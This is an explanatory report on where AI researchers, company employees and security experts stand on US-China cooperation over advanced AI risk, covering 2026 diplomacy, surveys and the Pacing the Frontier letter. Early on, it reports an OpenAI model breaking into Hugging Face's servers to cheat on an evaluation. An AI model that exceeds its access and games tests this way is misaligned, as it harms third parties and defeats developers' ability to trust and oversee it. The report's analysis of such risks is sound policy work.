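# Positions of AI researchers on international cooperation with China over advanced AI risk

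## What counts as cooperation with China on advanced AI risk?

Most of the companies that train the world's most capable AI systems are American or Chinese. Some of the people who build these systems believe that AI could one day escape human control, and the effects of such a failure would not stay within one country. Researchers and governments have therefore argued over whether the United States and China should work together on the danger, and how closely. Researchers have stated their positions in surveys, petitions, company essays and joint declarations, but these positions are hard to compare because "cooperation" can mean anything from a seminar between professors to a treaty that stops the largest training runs.

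The two countries are also close rivals. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. With so small a lead, any frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta) that slows down for safety has to consider who will overtake it, and so does the US government.

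### The dangers at issue

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work, but the White House uses "super intelligence", or SI, President Donald Trump's preferred term, for AI as a whole. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the term, though Beijing's own text of their agreement keeps "AI". An official "SI dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name is not evidence that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

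Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down advanced AI systems. It differs from misuse, in which a system does something harmful because its user wants it to. In July 2026 Hajdari reported that an OpenAI model had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a rival platform, to cheat on an evaluation. The model went beyond what its developers intended, and although it was far from being a system that nobody can switch off, events like this make researchers worry about stronger models. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a post by Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment, or making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

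Much of the urgency comes from automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each improved system builds a better successor. This could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one and leave people little time to notice and fix a fault. Developers in both countries are interested. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

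Officials who speak of "AI risk" may mean any of these dangers, or something more ordinary. Xi proposed in September 2026 that the two countries guard together against "misuse or malicious use", and in November he spoke of keeping AI under human control. An agreement on hackers and terrorists could fully satisfy the September wording without addressing loss of control.

### A ladder of engagement

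Engagement here means any deliberate contact with China on AI risk, from conversation to treaty. Most of what researchers and analysts have proposed falls into six levels. These are ordered roughly from least to most freedom of action that each side gives up.

1. Expert and official talks. The participants explain what worries them and commit their countries to nothing. Meetings between officials belong here, and so do track two dialogues, in which experts talk without formally representing their governments.
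2. Exchange of safety research. Laboratories or public institutes share test methods, technical practices and findings about how models fail. The difficulty is that knowledge of how to make a model reliable can also help to make it more capable.
3. An incident channel. One government uses a standing line to warn the other of an AI accident, or to ask whether something alarming was an accident at all.
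4. Joint work on verification. Specialists from both countries develop the means by which each party to an agreement could check that the others comply, for instance by accounting for advanced chips. They can start before there is any agreement to check.
5. A conditional agreement to slow down. Each side holds back its frontier development for as long as the other does the same, and may speed up again if the other cheats. Deliberately setting the speed of development in this way goes by the name of pacing.
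6. A binding halt. Both governments accept a legal duty to stop development beyond some line, and neither may resume on its own judgment.

These forms of cooperation are ordered by how much they demand of governments, but they need not be pursued in sequence. A supporter of a binding halt may think that years of polite talks would only use up the time available. Verification matters most to people who want a slowdown or a halt, since neither government is likely to restrain its own companies on the other's word. But one country can also work on verification without the other's involvement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from RAND, an American research institute, that would have the United States build technology to verify possible agreements while it continues to seek geopolitical advantage. Such work prepares for an agreement with China, but it counts as cooperation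 only when Chinese specialists take part.

Many people support limited cooperation but reject more ambitious forms. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to share technical best practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They oppose anything resembling arms control and would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thinks a formal agreement "may be near impossible" and is unnecessary at this stage. In her view, it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, made a similar forecast before the September summit, predicting that a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but narrower cooperation on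 the worst dangers was achievable.

People can support talks with China without trusting it. The former US officials interviewed in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) favoured dialogue because it would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, a reason hawks could accept without changing their view of China.

Export controls, the legal limits on selling China advanced chips or the machines that make them, are not on the ladder because they are a separate question from cooperation. People combine their answers to the two questions in ways that don't fit on a single scale from hawk to dove. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects no good faith from Beijing on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue together with maximum pressure through export controls, arguing that only pressure will change Beijing's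 calculation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reaches a similar combination from a very different starting point. In a September 2026 essay, he called for slowing AI development for the sake of safety. He wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions and also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports.

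MacCarthy, Schonander, McGuire and Amodei could all truthfully say they support cooperation with China on AI risk, but they would disagree about nearly everything above the second rung. Whether someone supports cooperation in general is therefore weak evidence of their views on any particular policy, and weakest for a slowdown.

### Two governments or many

Cooperation with China can be bilateral, between the United States and China alone, or multilateral, through a body or declaration that many states join. Trump took different positions on the two in November 2026. Speaking to an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. He then met Xi and told Fox News the same day that they both backed safety rules and would work on reasonable ones, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which relays AFP and Reuters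 reports.

China has pursued both forms. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union backed at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, and it has co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on AI safety. In July 2026 Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Hajdari counts 29 founding signatories, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South's demand for a say in the rules, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Western observers saw a deliberate attempt to set up a parallel, Chinese-led track. Washington was competing for the same audience. That month Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote American AI products abroad and to push back against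 European arguments for "AI sovereignty".

For reducing the risk from frontier systems, which countries join an organisation or pact matters more than what it is called. An organisation without the United States can spread training and standards, but it cannot slow the American companies at the frontier. Similarly, a pact confined to Western democracies could not slow Chinese companies.

### What the two governments did in 2026

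The United States and China held their first government-to-government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. The meeting produced no joint statement or shared project, and the dialogue then stalled. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to setting up the table. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude from it that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts. China announced a new dialogue after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

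Relations over the technology were poor by then. In April the White House had accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Distilling a model means training another one on its outputs, which is a cheap way to acquire some of its abilities. Beijing responded to such charges by saying that the United States wanted to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry", as the Associated Press reported in a story ABC News published in September. Axios also noted that both countries were testing what frontier models could do in offensive cyber operations, which made it hard for either to ask the other for restraint.

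The new dialogue began within trade diplomacy. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held it during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. The ministry planned to handle the follow-up through the same mechanism, so safety talks may suffer whenever tariff talks do. The current trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027.

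Trump lowered expectations on the morning of the summit by saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet the White House published an agreement a day later, and the Chinese government confirmed it the day after that. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which match closely apart from the quarrel over "SI" and "AI". Both establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", provide for a bilateral communication channel for incidents, and set the next exchange for November (the American text has "by November").

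On the ladder, this amounts to talks plus an incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had yet explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Without these details, a government could decide that an accident at its own laboratory did not qualify.

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. At a press conference the next day, Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as quoted by jacquesthibs. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and for AI to always remain under human control. It mentions neither joint guardrails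 nor the commitment that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on his return, that humans should be involved in any major military action and that AI should not take such action autonomously.

Bessent's version comes from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If the commitment holds, it limits how armies use AI but would not slow the development of any model, so it falls outside the ladder. "Joint guardrails" is too vague to place on it. Concern in Beijing appears to have grown. Three days before the meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that runaway AI could threaten human survival. But neither government has publicly accepted joint verification, a slowdown or a halt.

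In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In the interview in which he praised the military agreement, Bessent also defended these restrictions and argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The US government therefore already combines talks with export controls, much as McGuire and Amodei recommend for different reasons. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

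### Whose views are at issue

Analysts and former officials such as MacCarthy and McGuire help show the range of possible positions, but they do not build AI systems. Five groups of people who build these systems, or study how to keep them safe, have given some evidence of their views on China.

Chief executives, such as Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, speak the most and have the most at stake commercially, because they compete with Chinese developers and answer to US regulators. Their employees have sometimes gone further. In the Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to help pace the industry. Alignment researchers work at those companies, universities and non-profit institutes. They form the technical core of the AI safety community, a wider network that includes funders and advocates focused on catastrophic risk.

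Most machine-learning researchers work neither at a frontier developer nor on safety, and there is no reason to assume that they share alignment researchers' fears. Chinese researchers, whether at companies, universities or state institutes, need separate treatment because for them cooperation means working with the United States, which restricts their supply of chips.

The groups overlap, which complicates any count. Hubinger is both a company employee and an alignment researcher. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. A survey of safety specialists alone would have missed him.

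## What have surveys of AI researchers found?

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and have rarely covered China. In the most recent, a small poll of AI safety leaders in February 2026, many respondents wanted more effort to go into relations between the United States and China. Larger surveys of machine-learning researchers, from 2019 and 2024, suggest that the rivalry was not a major concern for most of them. None of the four most relevant surveys reports how many researchers would support an agreement with China.

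### AI safety leaders in 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees how large they thought the risks were and where more money and people should go. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers the 59 who agreed to have their answers published.

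One question listed 14 sub-fields and let each person pick up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Of the 58 people who answered, the largest numbers chose advocacy; policy and governance; corporate advocacy; and China-US relations. Technical AI safety research came tenth with 15%, so China-US relations must have drawn more. The organisers name only the other three as priorities in their summary, which suggests that China-US relations came fourth. With three choices each, not much more than half of the respondents could have picked a fourth-placed field.

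Respondents who wanted more money for work on China-US relations did not necessarily want an agreement. A funder could spend the money on unofficial meetings between experts, studies of Chinese policy, verification technology, or advising American officials how to bargain from strength, so supporters of a treaty and supporters of tight export controls could both have chosen this option. The question also concerned extra resources, so the answers partly reflected how neglected respondents thought each field was. One respondent explained that their answers to a neighbouring question mainly reflected which issues seemed most neglected. Technical research may have come tenth because respondents thought it already had ample resources, and someone who expects no treaty could still favour more money for a field with very few people in it.

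Respondents' comments were a little closer to policy proposals. One called China-US relations "highly important" but cautioned that the right answer depended on who was giving the money and how. Another wanted to add a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium and give it much more support, but acknowledged that it would be "a heavy lift".

As a group, the respondents were very worried about AI. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

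Readers cannot infer a position on China from estimates like these, or from the survey's strongest point of agreement. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the community to devote more resources to the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. Someone who fears this might want above all to keep the most powerful systems out of the Chinese Communist Party's hands, or might distrust any government that could acquire them. One respondent expected authoritarian risks to come from "natsec", shorthand for the national security establishment.

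As soon as the results appeared, a commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, had given them memos by central figures in the same circle, and had then presented the poll as the view of AI safety leaders. The commenter guessed that this circle accounted for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that the description of the guest list was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had mattered less than the commenter implied. The organiser said that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos got prominence, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

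The guest list is the more serious problem for measuring views on China. Another commenter named several groups outside the invited circle, including the Pause AI movement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and its allies, academic machine-learning researchers, and people around Anthropic, whom the commenter described as more positive about racing. An attendee thought that about half of these groups had decent representation at the summit. Campaigners for a pause and people who accept a race are likely to hold some of the firmest views on China, so a sample with few of either could make the community look more united than it is.

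### Alignment researchers and a pause

Many alignment researchers want AI development to slow down, regardless of their views on China. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a poll of about 125 of them for AE Studio, a technology company with an interest in alignment. More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development".

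Berg and colleagues report no questions about China, a treaty or international governance. Their statement didn't specify who would slow AI development. It could have meant a voluntary pause by a few companies, an American law, or a joint commitment by Washington and Beijing, and a respondent who supported one of these might have rejected the others. Berg and colleagues suggested asking how alignment researchers would react to a government-enforced pause. They had some reason to think enforcement would matter, because how much a person valued individual liberty was the best single predictor of support for a pause among the measures of personality and moral values they tested.

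The 60% figure is therefore evidence of support for what a conditional slowdown or a binding halt would achieve, but much weaker evidence of support for the bargain with China that either would require. Some who want a pause may believe the United States should stop regardless of what China does, while others may want one only if China joins.

The sample is skewed. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of their respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the alignment community gathers, and promised to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. Respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as at small non-profits. Most were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative.

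The survey also gives a reason to be careful with casual reports of what "the community" believes about China. Berg and colleagues asked respondents for their own views and then for a guess at their colleagues' views, and the guesses were badly wrong on several important points. For example, respondents believed that most alignment researchers expected AGI within five years and that most saw safety work and work on AI capabilities as incompatible, but neither was true. Since they misjudged one another on subjects they discuss constantly, they could easily misjudge one another's views on China, which nobody had polled.

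### Machine-learning researchers at large

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked ordinary machine-learning researchers directly about the rivalry. They wrote to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. The survey ran in September and October 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, so the results are best read as a record of opinion at that time.

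Zhang and colleagues showed each respondent five issues, drawn at random from a list of 13, and asked how important it was in the next ten years for "tech companies and governments to carefully manage" them. The scale ran from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Most issues scored around 2.5. "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" scored 1.77, the lowest of the 13. In 2018, 2,000 American adults gave the same issue an average rating of 2.52.

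The researchers surveyed may have been less indifferent to managing the US-China rivalry than their low rating suggests. Zhang and colleagues warned that the wording could explain the score, since a respondent might think the risks of competition are real but doubt that careful management by companies and governments would reduce them. The same respondents rated developing treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons about as high as most other items on the list, which supports that warning. They therefore saw considerable value in a treaty against a specific danger.

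Nationality accounts for part of the gap with the public. The public sample was entirely American, whereas a third of the researchers worked in Europe, where competition between the US and China may have seemed less relevant. Researchers with a first degree from a European university gave the issue 1.59, those with an American degree 1.90, and those with a Chinese degree 2.26. Each person rated only five issues, so at most about 200 would have rated this one, and the difference between the American and Chinese groups was not statistically significant. But even the American-educated researchers gave it a much lower score than the American public did.

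The higher rating among graduates of Chinese universities may hint at opinion inside China, but it is not a reliable measure of it. Of all respondents, 39% earned their first degree in Asia, but only 12% worked there. A separate survey of students in Beijing comes closer to measuring opinion inside China.

Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers how much they would trust various institutions to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98. The United Nations scored 1.74, compared with 1.06 among the American public. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. The three Chinese technology companies on the list (Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba) scored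 below every American company except Facebook. The American and Chinese governments both scored low.

These answers only partly support each side of the current debate. Advocates of cooperation can cite researchers' trust in international bodies, but researchers had little faith in the two governments that would have to make a bilateral deal. Researchers also distrusted Chinese companies, which those who want the United States to keep its lead can cite, though their strategy relies on an American government and military that researchers distrusted too. The ratings fit best with a preference for neutral scientific institutions. The question did not cover whether such institutions could restrain the United States or China.

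A much larger and more recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found that almost nobody named geopolitics as their main worry. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Geopolitics, which covered international competition and conflict, accounted for 0.2%, or roughly seven people, one of whom feared "a new cold war-era". The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

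O'Donovan and colleagues report no question about China or a treaty, so the 0.2% is the only figure in the paper that is directly about the subject. It counts only researchers whose foremost worry was the rivalry, and leaves out any who worried about it but worried more about something else. Someone who feared that a race would lead to loss of control might well have written about rogue AI, and someone who feared an AI arms race might have written about military uses of the technology. A direct question could get very different answers. Few of O'Donovan's respondents put existential risk first, for example, but in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

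O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Those who thought AGI inevitable, about half of the sample, were much more likely to agree than those who did not. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though only 5% of them did so. The paper also cites a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The poll asked about research priorities, so it doesn't show whether respondents wanted governments to impose the slower course or ask China to share it.

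The 2019 and 2024 results suggest that US-China relations were a specialist interest among machine-learning researchers. That may have changed, since both surveys came before the AI incidents of summer 2026 and before Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing them.

### National security and foreign policy experts

National security practitioners, who might help to negotiate or enforce an agreement, have answered more direct questions than the people who build AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of these practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The survey received 111 completed questionnaires from 350 invitations between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government.

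Most respondents (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed and 17% were uncertain. Most of the rest gave qualified support, with some doubting that such agreements could be enforced and others wanting non-binding norms first. More than half (54%) thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% thought it would reduce it.

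The arms control question did not name China, and it concerned weapons, whereas researchers worried about AI risk propose agreements that would limit the development of frontier models. The answers therefore do not show that security officials are keener on cooperation with China than AI researchers are. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38% of respondents chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

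Only 44% of the respondents rated international coordination as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, the lowest figure for any measure in the survey. Testing and evaluation of models rated highest, at 74% in one part of the report and 79% in another. Researchers can consistently support arms control and expect more from testing, since a government can begin testing at home without waiting for China.

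Comparing these practitioners with the safety leaders shows that support for international limits does not depend on a high estimate of extinction risk. Most of the practitioners put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within 50 years below 1%. The safety leaders' median was 25%, although their question also covered permanent disempowerment and ran to 2100. But the practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

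Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found their respondents through professional networks and personal recommendations, and they acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people with a strong interest in AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the institute's national security work, argued at the survey's launch that "it's very important that we start talking to the Chinese in detail" (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The survey had not asked respondents whether they agreed with his recommendation.

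The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts how AI and its governance would look in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that respondents saw a bilateral agreement between the United States and China as the most likely path to binding rules. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked them to suppose that a binding multilateral framework had emerged by 2035 and to choose who would most likely have driven it. The other options included the European Union, and the United States with its close partners. Experts could choose the United States and China even if they thought any such framework improbable or harmful, so their answers to this question are forecasts and don't show support for an agreement.

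More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and Brandt and Segal themselves call a US-China agreement "a dim prospect". In CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 53% of respondents thought a conflict between the two countries would fragment governance, while more than 70% thought a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make it more coherent. They considered an accident the most likely trigger for change. At least one of the safety leaders polled in February also pictured a crisis leading to change, and wanted to lay the groundwork for a response beforehand.

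## What did employees of the leading AI companies ask for in July 2026?

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the frontier developers asked the US government to start laying groundwork of this kind. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Unlike the surveys, it comes almost entirely from employees of the companies that would have to slow down. The letter is weak evidence of their views on China, because it never mentions the country and only three of the 70 people who added comments on the first day mentioned it.

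### One request

The signatories explain their reasoning on the letter's site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, there is "a real risk" that capabilities will grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may then need "the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools for all frontier developers to slow down together.

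The signatories' one request was for the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The employees wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support when that time comes, according to Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, overstates the request. Many opponents made the same mistake.

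Wildeford's description fits the letter better than it fits some of its signatories. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous but wanted the option to slow down in case it became so. Both could sign because the letter commits them only to preparing.

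The signatories did not explain what the tools would be, what evidence would justify using them, or who would decide. The policy researcher Tim Fist made a similar criticism, adding that the letter offered lawmakers no conclusive evidence of the risks. In one of the first practical programmes linked to the letter, he suggested starting with the government's own capacity to monitor AI development, more transparency from companies, and better enforcement of export controls on chips, a measure aimed at China.

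The signatories also did not say which countries should join the "international effort". A project limited to the United States, Britain and Japan would fit the wording. But the argument about competitive pressure between countries makes little sense unless China takes part. If the request is read as including China, it amounts to joint work on verification, the fourth rung of the ladder, to prepare for a conditional slowdown, the fifth.

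Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The blogger thezvi, who endorsed the letter, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that choosing "pace" over "pause" or "shutdown" let people sign without believing that the time to intervene had come. He read a phrase about building on existing work to monitor model releases as a pitch to the White House. The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, so the signatories could present their request as an extension of its policy.

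### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the site from the first day, counted 1,134 signatories, including 267 who withheld their names. The total passed 1,200 the next day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave it as 1,324 on 2 August, and the letter's site later showed 1,386.

Employees of four American companies made up 98% of the first-day signatories. The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. The letter therefore isn't evidence of what researchers at Chinese companies think.

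Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by that evening, and thezvi relayed his figures. Trask searched the site for each employer's name and divided the number of matches by the company's employee count on LinkedIn. He gave no figure for Meta.

| Employer | Signatures in akrolsmir's copy | Signatures in Trask's count | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
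| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

On these figures, an Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee and five times as likely as a Google DeepMind employee. The ranking is probably right, but the percentages are rough. LinkedIn users report their own jobs, and the totals include sales staff and recruiters, a few of whom also signed, as well as researchers. The Google figure is the least reliable because its denominator appears to cover only Google DeepMind, while its numerator includes anyone who listed Google as their employer, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. The true share at Google DeepMind is therefore probably below 1.9%.

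About 4% of staff across the three companies had signed the letter by the first evening. The others may have disagreed with it, worried about their careers or not seen it in time, so the lack of a signature doesn't show that they opposed it.

Support was much stronger among senior staff, at least in research. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, and so did Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, who founded the company with him. At OpenAI, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, both signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Google DeepMind's signatories included its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and its head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, was first on the list. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence,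 signed after the first day. Evan Hubinger also signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest within weeks.

Amodei was the only chief executive of the four big companies among the prominent signatories. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were not among them, although OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and one signatory, Stephanie Chan, credited Hassabis with publicly supporting the ability to slow down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta complained on the same day that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The only developer that thezvi found conspicuously missing was xAI, Elon Musk's company, which was by then part of SpaceX.

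People could sign and still favor tough policies toward China. Only the day before, Amodei had called for tighter controls on the chips that help China build powerful models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

### What signatories wrote about China

Signatories could add a comment in a personal capacity, and akrolsmir's copy contains all 70 comments from the first day. Three name China, another 17 call for international coordination or international rules without naming it, and the other 50 neither name China nor call for such measures.

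Another reader might classify a few comments differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "the world" was locked in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow it, and William Li, also of OpenAI, wanted the "democratic engagement of international peoples". Neither explicitly asked for coordination between countries. Including both would raise the count from 17 to 19.

The three who named China had quite different views of it. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, was the most optimistic. He wrote that "China has indicated a desire to collaborate on safety and governance", and he wanted to work with China. He did not discuss whether the desire was sincere.

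Jeff Klingner, another Google engineer, argued that companies in both countries may privately want to slow down but keep racing because each assumes the others don't. He thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various laboratories could see that everyone else also wanted to slow down. A public letter can help, but one with hardly any signatures from outside four American companies can only show Chinese researchers what Americans think, not show Americans what Chinese researchers think. Even if each side believed the other wanted to slow down, they would still need a way to check each other's conduct.

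Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, was more worried. He expected coordination between American laboratories to be feasible, perhaps even straightforward, but saw "a geopolitical arms race with China" as a much larger threat. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists, as he told it, went ahead with their test despite a fear of igniting the atmosphere. He feared that competition would again lead people to accept terrible risks, and that this could disempower humanity. The danger he described came from the race itself, in which American recklessness would matter as much as Chinese, so his comment was not a hawkish one.

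Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, came closest to the view that America must stay ahead. He is among the 17 because he did not name China, though he probably meant China. Moore wrote that the United States "should maintain its edge in AI" and avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. He still supported the letter, on condition that any slowdown be enforceable, internationally coordinated and designed so that countries outside it gain nothing. People could accept these terms whether or not they trust China, which helps explain why Moore and Thiessen are on the same list.

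Most of the others in this group wanted a broader arrangement than one between two governments. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that a slowdown "needs to be global". Ullas Gargi of Meta took the treaty that protected the ozone layer as a model. An anonymous OpenAI employee wanted an international effort independent of any single country, although the letter was addressed to Washington. Praneet Rathi of Anthropic, however, expected the US government to play a crucial part in coordinating laboratories in the US and abroad.

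In a separate post that thezvi quotes, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, saw no need to start with a global mechanism. "The U.S. and China seem like all you'd need to begin with", he wrote, and countries that the two could influence might then join. His reasoning suits a slowdown at the frontier, where nearly all the leading companies are American or Chinese, but it would be less suited to rules on the use of AI, because every country has users.

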